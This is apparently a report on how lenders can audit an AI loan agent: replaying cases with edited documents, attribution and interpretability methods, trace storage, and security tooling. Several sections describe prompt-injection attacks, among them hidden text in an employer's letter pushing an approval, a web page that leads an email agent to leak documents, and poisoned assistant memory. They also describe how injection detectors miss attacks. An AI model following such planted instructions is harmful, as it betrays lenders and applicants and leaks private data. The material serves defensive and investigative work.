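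A few reruns could easily mislead the lender. An agent that refuses 90% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all three runs, so it would probably look perfectly consistent.

The experiment shows that including the letter made a refusal much more likely for this application and this version of the agent. The agent's stated reason, the debt ratio, was therefore incomplete.

Comparing refusal rates with and without the letter doesn't prove that the refusal in the applicant's file depended on it. Suppose the true rates are exactly 90% with the letter and 35% without it. Of 100 runs with the letter, 90 end in refusal. If 35 of those 90 would have ended in refusal without the letter too, the letter made the difference in the other 55, or 61% of the refusals. If the ten approvals would all have been refusals without the letter, only 25 of the 90 would have been refusals anyway,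 and the letter made the difference in the other 65, or 72%. The recorded refusal therefore probably depended on the letter.

The experiment also doesn't identify which part of the letter mattered. The agent may have responded to the contract's end date, which the policy allows it to consider, or to the employer's address, which could be a poor or even unlawful reason. The lender would have to repeat the test on a sample of applications to learn how the agent treats letters in general.

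### Removing a document or rewriting it

Leaving out the letter also makes the application incomplete, so some of the seven refusals may have occurred because the letter was missing. The applicant, however, wants to know whether a permanent contract would have led to approval. To answer that, the lender should keep the letter and replace "ends in four months" with "is permanent", which also limits the change to one fact.

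Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use the same approach to test citations in *Cited but Unused*. They replace a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false fact, and answered from memory if it repeats the original. In six small open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory. In the four larger models, most of those claims still had citations. The lender could run the same test on the agent's citation of the 35% debt limit.

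The edit itself can affect the result. A 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its records, their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave the passage's value but added that the source seemed wrong.

An incomplete edit also distorts the results. An earlier version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In the loan case, if the lender rewrites the letter but a payslip still shows the contract's end date, the replay tests how the agent handles a contradiction.

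### Documents that work together

Removing documents one at a time can miss causes, just as changing the scoring model's inputs one at a time can. If the payslip and the letter both give the contract's end date, removing only one might not change the recommendation, because the agent can read the date in the other. The lender would have to remove both to find out whether the date mattered.

A document may also matter only when combined with another. The letter affects this applicant because the debt ratio is above the limit and the agent has to consider an exception. With a ratio of 30%, the same letter might make no difference. Testing every combination of the bank statements, letter and policy would take eight versions, or 160 runs at 20 runs per version.

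The same problem arises with steps. If a failure occurs only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears fully responsible. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility between them. In an invented system with this structure, the method attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91 to the two steps, and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step.

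### When one change alters the later steps

In the loan trace, the agent fetched every document before its final model call, so the lender can replay just that call with the edited letter in its input. This is harder with an agent that uses the results of each search to choose the next one.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested such an agent on questions about Wikipedia. They deleted one document that the agent had read, then reran everything after that point. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't give her party. Without her name, the agent couldn't make the search that found the answer.

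Across 23,322 such deletions, about 36% of the documents helped the agent even though they didn't help a separate model answer the question directly. But only 3.3% of all the documents helped the separate model, so nearly any document that mattered to the agent would fall into this group. Deleting a document also slightly improved the final answer on average, so some of the 36% may be documents the agent didn't need, where the run happened to go worse after the deletion.

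Rerunning an early step also reruns every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important when a later one caused the failure. To avoid this, Shah looks for the latest step at which a rerun still significantly changes the outcome. If rerunning the loan agent's final call often led to approval, the decision was still open when the agent made that call. Shah tested this rule only on synthetic systems with known causes.

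*CausalFlow* (2026) also looks for a repair. It replaces one step in a failed run, reruns the steps after it, and searches for the smallest change that makes the run succeed.

The lender also has to decide what happens when the replayed agent calls its tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, where the tools return current data, from a controlled replay, where the agent receives the recorded results. A live rerun of the loan might include a new bank statement, so a different recommendation wouldn't show that the letter mattered. In a controlled replay, the agent may make a request that has no recorded result, so the lender needs a rule for that case, such as returning an error or stopping the run. It also has to disable any tool that acts on the outside world, so that the applicant doesn't get an email from each of the 40 replays.

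### What the lender has to store

A replay needs a more complete record than most reviews do.

| What to store | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | A newer version may respond differently |
| The settings actually sent, such as temperature and output limit | Default settings can change, and the log may show settings that the program never sent |
| The full prompt, including instructions, tool definitions and earlier messages | Any of these may affect the recommendation |
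| Any encrypted reasoning that the provider returned | The next model call may depend on it |
| The text of the retrieved documents | A file name may now lead to a different policy |
| Each tool call's arguments, result and errors, including retries | The controlled replay has to return the same information |
| The code that turns the agent's answer into "approve" or "refuse" | The same answer could produce a different recorded result |

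A hash of the policy would show that the file had changed, but the lender can't reconstruct the old text from it. If masking has replaced account numbers in the stored prompt with placeholders, a replay sends the model a different input. The lender would need a full copy, with tighter access rules, to repeat the original run.

Khatchadourian's records show how logs can be misleading. Some listed a temperature of zero for calls to Anthropic's models, although the program hadn't sent a temperature. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an answer, it filled in a default, and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's decisions.

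The study covered 2,957 runs on synthetic financial tasks. In one task involving faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 recorded the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For one record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", though only one called the tool that escalates the case to a person. A lender that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

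### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Language models normally choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same input can lead to different recommendations. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token, which should remove the variation but often doesn't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured the variation that remains at temperature zero. Researchers sent an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

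This happens because computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, because the computer drops the 0.1 when it rounds the sum, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs huge numbers of additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. Other customers' traffic can therefore slightly change the model's calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can be enough to change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

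Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the fastest repeatable version.

A lender that runs an open-weight model could use this method, but a customer of a hosted model couldn't, because it can't change the software on the provider's servers. Khatchadourian warns that even setting a seed, the number that starts the random choices, doesn't guarantee the same result. The Feynman test also measured differences in wording rather than in decisions, and the loan agent could write 80 different explanations while recommending refusal in all of them.

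Even if the same input always produced the same recommendation, a single comparison wouldn't be enough. If refusal and approval were almost tied, changing the date format in the letter might reverse the result. The lender would need to make several irrelevant edits and check that they changed the recommendation much less often than the edit to the contract did.

### When the model version is gone

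Providers withdraw old model versions, so a complaint may arrive after the version that assessed the application is no longer available. The lender can still send the stored input to a newer model, but this tests only the newer model. Even if the newer model recommends refusal with both versions of the letter, the older one may have treated them differently.

It is safest to run the experiment while the original model version is still available. A lender could run it routinely for a sample of refusals and for any disputed case. When a provider announces that it will withdraw a version, the lender could also run past cases on both the old and new versions. If the edited letter had much the same effect on each, a later replay on the newer version would be somewhat more informative. With an open-weight model, the lender can avoid the problem of withdrawal by keeping the model files and the software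 that runs them.

### Finding the influential passage automatically

A reviewer may not know which document to suspect. Context attribution methods score every passage by how much it affected the output.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removing random sets of sentences. For each set, the software calculates how likely the model would be to write the original answer from the sentences that remain. It then fits a simple equation:

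log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

Here v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is a constant. The weight w is the sentence's score. If the sentence about the contract has a weight of 2, removing it divides the odds of the original answer by about 7.4. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

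In one example, ContextCite took 32 extra passes through the model for an input of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. Across three benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 passes matched or outperformed the alternatives, including one-at-a-time removal. It also ranked an injected instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, which would help a security team examine a suspicious letter. These tests used two small models from 2024.

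A reviewer has to choose carefully which part of the answer to explain. If the reviewer selects "Repayments are 40% of income", the bank statements should get a high score and the letter almost none, even if the letter decided the case. Selecting "Refuse" is better, but the method keeps the text before that word fixed, including the agent's statement that the debt ratio exceeds the limit. "Refuse" may therefore be likely with or without the letter. A full replay avoids this problem because the agent writes the whole recommendation again.

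*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that needs less computation. AT2 estimates each passage's effect from the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 passes through the model. After that, explaining an answer takes less than half the time of one pass, and the results are about as accurate as those of methods that remove passages many times. Compared with a method that uses 32 passes per answer, AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 answers.

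Later studies found weaknesses that these methods share. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared models before and after training them on some of the documents. Once a model knew a document's content, removing the document might no longer affect the answer. For one 8-billion-parameter model, each of the four methods tested produced rankings before and after training that overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. A low score for the lending policy could therefore mean that the policy was irrelevant, or that the model already knew about such limits.

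Abbas and colleagues also found that removing one passage at a time did poorly at separating claims based on the passages from claims based on memory. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), fast methods can also fail when passages interact and provide no formal guarantee of accuracy. The paper proposes a method with such a guarantee, but its experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters.

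A lender could use attribution to pick out a few passages, then edit those passages and run full replays.

### Reading the model's activations

Replay shows how changing the input changes the output, but not what happens in between. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while turning an input into an output.

Researchers use several methods. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that recognizes something in a model's activations, such as the faulty steps in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. A probe might detect in the loan model's activations that the contract is temporary, but that fact can be present without affecting the recommendation.

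Learned features are recurring patterns that software finds in the activations without a list of what to look for. Researchers then work out what each pattern represents, often by looking at the texts in which it appears. An attribution graph maps how these features affect one another and the output for a particular prompt. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on this research, recounts how Anthropic has used this kind of analysis to trace reasoning steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku that didn't appear in its answers.

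*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the model, the method calculates how a small change in the activations would affect what the model writes later, averaged over 1,000 texts. It uses these averages to translate the activations for a new prompt into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to write.

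Some of the words the lens shows appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In another example, the lens showed that the model had internally flagged some search results as a prompt injection. For the loan, the lens might show "temporary" or "risk" while the model processes the letter, even if the recommendation uses neither word.

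Such a word would suggest what caused the refusal but wouldn't prove it. The researchers would have to suppress the corresponding activations and see whether the recommendation changed. Gurnee and colleagues did this in other settings. In safety tests, suppressing activations associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes revealed harmful behavior that the model hadn't otherwise shown.

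The lens also leaves much of the model's processing unexplained. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it could miss "fixed-term contract". Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the part of the activations that it describes. The letter may therefore have affected the recommendation even if no word related to employment appears in the list.

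Agents also make activation patching harder. In this method, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. The two runs have to match closely, or the copied activations won't fit their new context. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tried to create matched runs of a web agent by removing the option it had chosen in its first step. Over the next three steps, the original and changed runs chose the same action in only 28%, 22% and 27% of pairs. The runs had moved to different parts of the website, so swapping their later activations no longer made sense. The loan agent's final call is easier to study, because two versions of its input can differ by only a few words.

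### Which methods a customer can use

| Method | What the lender needs | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with an edited document | The stored input and the same model version | Possible until the provider withdraws the version |
| ContextCite | The probability of a given text | Possible only if the provider supplies it |
| AT2 | The model's attention weights | Not possible without the provider's help |
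| Probes | The model's activations | Not possible without the provider's help |
| Learned features, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens | Activations and usually the model's parameters | Not possible without the provider's help |

Anthropic could apply the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it owns the model. A lender that uses the same model through Anthropic's service doesn't receive the activations, and neither does its observability product.

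A lender that runs an open-weight model can access everything in the table. It still needs software that captures activations while the model runs, since OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls have no field for them. Researchers can view Jacobian lens results for some open models on Neuronpedia, a public website, but the site is for studying models rather than monitoring live loan decisions.

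## How traces are combined with security tools

A replay can show whether the employer's letter changed the recommendation, but someone first has to suspect the letter. To find reasons for suspicion, the lender's security team checks for tampering with documents, accounts or the agent, and compares the agent's traces with records from the lender's networks, laptops and login systems.

### Finding the AI systems in use

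The team can't examine traces from systems it doesn't know about. A credit officer might paste bank statements into a chatbot through a personal account, or the loan-processing software might gain an AI summary feature in a routine update. Neither the chatbot nor the summary feature would send anything to the lender's trace store.

A network log can show that an officer's laptop connected to a chatbot's website, but usually not which account the officer used or what they pasted. If the officer used their own phone at home, the lender has no log. The summary feature is harder to find, because the call to the model comes from the software vendor's servers and the lender's network log shows only the usual traffic to that vendor. The lender has to learn about the feature from the vendor's settings, release notes or contract.

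Software on the laptop can record more. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a sensor that runs on more than 7,200 machines at Uber. Once an hour, it reads the files that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on the laptop and reconstructs each session, from the user's prompt to the tool calls. The sensor needs code for each agent's file format, so it would miss chatbots used in a browser and agents it has no code for.

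In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) propose using observability data to find unapproved systems. In a test on the workspace of a company named Acme Financial Services, their software found a custom model in live use that was missing from the company's AI register. However, it found the model in Amazon's list of models in the company's cloud account, not in the traces. Traces can reveal an unregistered system only if that system sends them. The framework's developers ran the test on a single workspace, so it demonstrates the idea but doesn't show how much such a search would miss.

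Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* recommends tracking the share of a company's AI systems that emit logs and traces. If the lender knows of 20 systems and 18 emit traces, its coverage is 90%. If it also has ten systems that it doesn't know about and that emit nothing, the true figure is 60%, but the dashboard will still show 90%.

Vendors now sell discovery tools. In *Security Dashboard for AI*, Lowe (2026) announced Microsoft's version, which covers agents, apps and platforms. According to ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026), Microsoft's research found that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents in daily operations. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents the companies' security teams have approved.

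### Configuration and permissions

A check of an agent's permissions shows what it could have done beyond the actions recorded in its trace. The loan agent only needs to read documents and write a recommendation. If its developers also gave it access to the lender's email account, a regular permission check would reveal this, but a normal trace wouldn't, because the agent never uses the account.

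Bandara and colleagues' software made several checks of this kind. It found a storage folder that anyone on the internet could open, and a login policy that let 91% of users stay signed in indefinitely without a second proof of identity. It also found a program that requested `gpt-4o-latest` instead of a fixed model version.

These checks record the settings at one moment, so they can miss a permission that someone added and removed between checks. They also can't detect the misuse of a permission that the agent properly holds. For example, the loan agent has to read letters from employers, and that access is all an attacker needs to influence the recommendation.

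### Gateways and guardrails

The AI gateway described earlier can block calls as well as log them. If the lender forbids the loan agent to send email, the gateway blocks the attempt and records which rule applied. The agent's own trace may show only a failed call. Li and colleagues chose the laptop sensor over a gateway for their main record. They say a gateway is easier to implement but captures less context, such as the user's original prompt and the software installed on the machine.

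A guardrail checks the content of a call. Many companies use a small classifier to catch prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The classifier scores each document before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the document or stops the run. The trace then includes the score and the action taken.

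A guardrail can also change the recommendation. In the replay experiment, the agent recommended refusal much less often without the employer's letter, so a guardrail that wrongly drops the letter could lead the agent to recommend approval. A reviewer would need the guardrail's entry in the trace to understand why.

### How many injections guardrails catch

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 injection detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model to collect clean results, then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. Any result that differed from its clean version counted as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

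For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of clean texts caused a false alarm, then measured the share of injected texts the detector caught. The table shows five of the detectors, and its second column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks each would have blocked at its default threshold.

| Detector | Harmless tasks blocked | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
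|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 3% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| PIGuard | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69% | Under 1% | 10% | Under 1% |

A lender that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a detector that misses nearly every AgentDojo attack. PIGuard also gave its highest possible score to the harmless message "Password updated." PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These include none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test used the same kinds of emails and tables.

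Training a detector on an attack's wording helped much less than training it on the kind of text in which the attack appears. PIGuard's training data included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the texts with instructions from its training data and 56% of those with other instructions. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no exact copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the agent-related data it used.

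Detection rates would probably be lower in real use. Liu set each threshold on the same clean texts used in the test, and all the attacks came from public collections. An attacker who knows which detector the lender uses can keep rewording an instruction until it passes. The study also didn't cover commercial detection services.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found similar trade-offs between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. The detector ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of injections hidden in outside content and raised false alarms on 4.2% of harmless inputs. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. When the study used a language model as the detector, changing the wording of its instructions moved the catch rate from 11% to 93% and the false alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

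Detectors have particular trouble with harmless text that resembles an attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), on a test set that included such text, a detector called LLM Guard caught no attacks when the false-alarm rate was held to 1%, and 0.3% of attacks when the rate was 5%. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two general safety classifiers wrongly flagged 15% and 18% of difficult harmless inputs, while two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47%. But the general classifiers caught far fewer attacks.

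Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 letters the lender receives contain hidden instructions, and the detector catches 82% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters. It will flag about 8 of the 10 and about 100 harmless letters, so only about one alert in 13 will be real. If the agent reads four documents per application and false alarms are independent, almost 4% of honest applicants will have at least one document flagged.

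The lender can measure false alarms by running a detector on its own past documents. In Liu's study, false-alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but detection rates weren't.

### Whether the officer or the agent acted

Some agents use the login of the person who started them. If the loan agent does this, the document system will record that Officer 312 opened the employer's letter even when the agent opened it. If the letter was open, according to the log, during the 40 seconds before the officer accepted the recommendation, a reviewer might conclude that the officer had read it, even if the agent had opened it in the background for another task.

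Giving the agent its own account solves this problem, because the log can then record both the agent and the officer it was acting for. But the officer may have given the same agent several tasks at once, and the log may not show which task an action belonged to.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a grant of authority from a person to an agent. In one of its examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a messaging program, posts a draft summary there and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. An investigator would count one task by grouping the actions by time, two by grouping them by program and five by grouping them by trace, and the records are consistent with all three counts.

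The paper's proof generalizes this. Any set of at least two actions can be divided between two delegations in two different ways. If no recorded field depends on the delegation, both divisions produce the same records, so no software can determine from those records alone which division is correct. This follows almost directly from the missing field, but it shows that better analysis can't always make up for the field's absence. The paper's first illustration doesn't work, because its two supposedly different groupings put the same three actions together, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

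Mishra and Sharad also simulated three kinds of workflow. Grouping by trace typically recovered only 6% of a delegation's actions when an agent ran several subtasks in parallel, and 4% when the agent repeatedly failed and tried again. It recovered all of the actions when several agents cooperated, because each delegation happened to produce one connected trace. The researchers deliberately simulated difficult conditions, so these percentages don't show how often real investigations fail. Some figures for the other grouping methods differ between the paper's text and its table of results.

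In their solution, a gateway creates a delegation ID when the officer assigns a task. The gateway ties the ID to the officer's verified login, attaches it to every tool call and links it to the IDs of any agents that the first agent starts. If an action arrives without an ID, the gateway marks it as unknown. In a small test, this added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The application number in the loan trace partly serves the same purpose, but only in systems that receive it.

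The gateway can't record actions that bypass it, and a delegation ID doesn't show whether the officer wanted the action. If a hidden instruction in the letter caused the agent to email the bank statements to a stranger, the log would still correctly attribute the email to the officer's loan review.

### Correlation in a SIEM

A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers logs from across a company so that the security team can search them together. Microsoft's own SIEM is called Sentinel. Microsoft advises customers to send their SIEM logs of agent interactions from Purview, its data-governance product, and traces from Foundry, its platform for building agents.

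The lender could write a rule that raises an alert when an agent reads a document from outside the company and then, in the same conversation, sends an attachment to an outside address. Either event alone would be ordinary. Microsoft also recommends recording an agent's normal behavior and looking for departures from it. For example, if the loan agent usually fetches three documents and suddenly fetches 30, the team should find out why.

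Such a rule responds to the order of events rather than their purpose. The alert would also trigger if an agent read an employer's letter and then emailed the employer a form to confirm the letter. The rule depends on identifiers that link the agent's trace to the email log.

Li and colleagues report results from more than ten months of this work at Uber, where their system handles over 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones using the source code of the tools, descriptions of known attacks and company policies. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real problems and 49% were false alarms. The other 17% were genuine detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. These figures cover only sessions that raised an alert, so they don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

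On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built, their system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. Meta's LlamaFirewall caught only 8 of the 42 attacks, but it caught 37 of 38 when the same team tested it on AgentDojo. The team was testing its own system against competitors, but the large gap between LlamaFirewall's two results is consistent with Liu's finding that results depend heavily on the benchmark.

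Most of the real problems at Uber involved exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The system found hundreds that employees had accidentally shared outside the company's network. By the time an alert appeared, the credential had often already left the network, so Uber added a check that scans prompts before they reach the coding agents. Of the 212 credentials this check flagged, 206 were real. A simple pattern search was enough because access keys have recognizable formats, unlike a misleading sentence in an employer's letter.

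Some companies sell both tracing and security tools. Microsoft offers Foundry's tracing and Sentinel, and Cisco owns Splunk, whose software many security teams use as a SIEM. Mishra and Sharad work at Cisco, so their employer has an interest in the problem they describe. Buying both products from one company may make them easier to connect, but if nobody recorded a delegation ID, it will still be missing.

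### The email-agent attack, step by step

Microsoft gives an example that shows how the records can be used together. A research agent passes an email agent a web page with hidden instructions, and the email agent then leaks documents.

| Step | What ordinary monitoring shows | What the additional fields show |
|---|---|---|
| The email agent asks for research | A successful call | Permissions: the email agent can read internal documents and send them outside |
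| The research agent fetches the page | A successful download | Source: a public website. Trust level: untrusted |
| The research agent returns the text | A successful hand-off | Trust level: now trusted, although nobody checked the text |
| The email agent sends the documents | A successful email | Tool arguments: an outside recipient and attachments unrelated to the request |

An investigator would probably start with the last row, because the recipient and attachments show the harm. They could then follow the trace back to the hand-off, where outside text was given too much trust. With only the tool arguments, the investigator would know that documents had leaked but might blame a careless user or a model error.

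The trust level is useful only if software outside the model assigns it and carries it over to any text derived from the source. If the research agent summarizes the web page in its own words, the summary must keep the "untrusted" label because it may still contain the instruction. The lender could also use the label to prevent the attack, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent that has read untrusted text sends anything outside the company. Microsoft's example is hypothetical, and its article doesn't test how often these fields would expose a real attack.

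### A doctored employer's letter

An applicant could doctor the letter in two ways. The simpler would be to change "ends in four months" to "is permanent". The letter would then contain a false statement but no instruction, so an injection detector would have nothing to find. The trace would show that the applicant supplied the letter and that the agent read it normally. The lender could discover the change only by checking with the employer or comparing the letter with another document.

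The applicant could instead add text that people don't notice but the model reads, telling it to recommend approval. The four fields that exposed the email attack are much less revealing here:

| Field | What the loan trace shows | Why it may not raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The applicant uploaded the letter | Honest applicants do the same |
| Trust level | Untrusted | Every applicant's letter has this label |
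| Tool arguments | The agent opened the usual documents | The attack needs no additional tool call |
| Permissions | The agent can only recommend | A recommendation is all the attacker wants |

The fields help the security team decide where to look, but the evidence is in the letter's text. If the lender stored what the model received, a reviewer can compare it with the page as a person would see it. A metadata-only trace, like the default one described earlier, wouldn't allow this comparison.

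Detection rates from tests in which the attacker wants the agent to take an action also may not apply to attacks that change its recommendation. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent act. BIPIA includes a group of attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question, which is closer to changing "refuse" to "approve". In Liu's tests, a general language model used as a detector caught 57% of the AgentDojo attacks but only 1% of this BIPIA group. Its instructions covered unwanted actions but not altered answers. A small detector called Sheltron caught 87% of the same group. A lender should therefore test its guardrail with hidden instructions that target the recommendation.

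If the security team finds such an instruction, it knows that someone manipulated the input. Microsoft notes that detailed logs can help a team tell an attack from a model error. But finding the instruction doesn't prove that it worked. The agent may have ignored it and recommended approval because the applicant's job was secure. To find out, the lender would have to replay the case with only the hidden text removed.

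If the team finds no manipulation, the agent may still have misread the income, given too much weight to the employer's address or misunderstood the lending policy. Security records also can't show whether the officer would have made the same decision without the recommendation.

Companies have already tried to influence AI recommendations in this way. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain hidden instructions. These are meant to plant a lasting preference in the assistant's memory when a user clicks the button. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how many recommendations changed.

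For a company choosing suppliers, the manipulation could happen weeks before the decision. An employee might click a supplier's button in March and then, in May, ask the assistant to compare suppliers. The trace from May might show the stored preference but not the web page it came from. Microsoft therefore recommends linking an agent's records for as long as its memory lasts, rather than only within one request.

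### The trace store as a target

The traces that help a lender investigate an attack are also valuable to an attacker, because they could contain personal data, including entire bank statements. Bandara and colleagues scanned 2,847 traces from Acme's projects and found 112 full names, 43 email addresses, 19 phone numbers and 7 Australian tax file numbers that nobody had removed.

Observability platforms may also store customers' keys for AI models, to run evaluators or repeat a prompt. In May 2026, attackers reached such keys at Braintrust, which sells AI evaluation and observability tools. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May after a report of suspicious behavior. It locked the affected Amazon cloud account and emailed customers the next day, advising them to replace their keys.

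Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected at least one customer. Three others reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models, as would happen if someone else were using their keys. The company said it hadn't found wider exposure, but its investigation was still under way. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's notice confirming unauthorized access to the cloud account. An executive at another security company told SecurityWeek that the keys probably belonged to customers such as Dropbox and Stripe, but that was his inference. SecurityWeek's report concerns stolen keys, so it isn't evidence that the attackers also read customers' traces.

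Researchers have found flaws in other observability products. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain Uncovering an Account Takeover Vulnerability in LangSmith* describes a flaw that could let an attacker take over a user's account if the user visited a malicious website while logged in. According to Miggo Security, LangSmith processes nearly a billion events a day. Its maker, LangChain, fixed the hosted service within about two weeks of receiving the report and released a patch for customers' own installations five days later. eSecurity Planet's *Hack the AI Brain* warns that those customers must install the patch themselves.

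OSV's *CVE-2026-41487* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that ordinary members of a Langfuse project could retrieve stored model keys that their role shouldn't have let them see. Version 3.167.0 fixed the flaw, which had been present since version 3.68.0.

The lender can limit the damage by giving the observability platform its own model key with a low spending limit and keeping the text of documents in separate storage with stricter access controls. It also has to control who can change the records. An intruder who could edit them could delete the hidden instruction from the stored letter, and a later reviewer would find nothing wrong with the letter.

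## Measuring how far the model influenced the human decision

A lender that has linked its traces to its decision records can see what its officers did with each recommendation. To measure the model's influence, the lender also has to estimate what the officers would have done without the recommendation.

### What the linked records show

The lender can calculate several figures for each officer, type of loan or version of the agent.

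| Measure | Calculation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Recommendations followed, divided by recommendations shown | The officer may have reached the same view alone |
| Override rate | Recommendations rejected or changed, divided by recommendations shown | The officer may be correcting an error or making one |
| Time spent | Time of decision minus time of display | The officer may have read the file earlier, or left the desk |
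| Edits | Differences between the agent's text and the officer's final text | The officer may improve the wording without questioning the result |
| Evidence opened | Share of cases in which the officer opened the source documents before deciding | An officer can open a document without reading it |

People can override good advice, so a high override rate is not proof of careful review. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a study in which 90% of judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. It also cites research on hiring managers who overruled recommendations because of personal biases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises the same concern about loans. If officers reject the model's approvals more often for one ethnic group, their overrides can leave that group worse off than if the model had decided alone.

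### Why a 92% acceptance rate doesn't measure influence

The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how far the agent influenced decisions. Suppose officers follow 92% of its recommendations. If they would have made all the same decisions alone, the agent changed none of them. If they would have agreed with it in only 60% of cases when deciding alone, it changed at least 32% of their decisions.

Research on courts suggests that how often people agree with a tool can be a poor measure of how much it influences them. The Public Safety Assessment helps US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to *Man and machine* (2026), judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which giving judges the assessment had little overall effect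 on their decisions. The two results may come from different courts, but both can be true, because a judge can often agree with a tool even if it rarely changes the judge's mind.

An override can also hide the model's influence. A loan officer who would have lent 20,000 might lend only 8,000 after seeing a recommendation to refuse. The software records an override, although the recommendation reduced the loan by 12,000.

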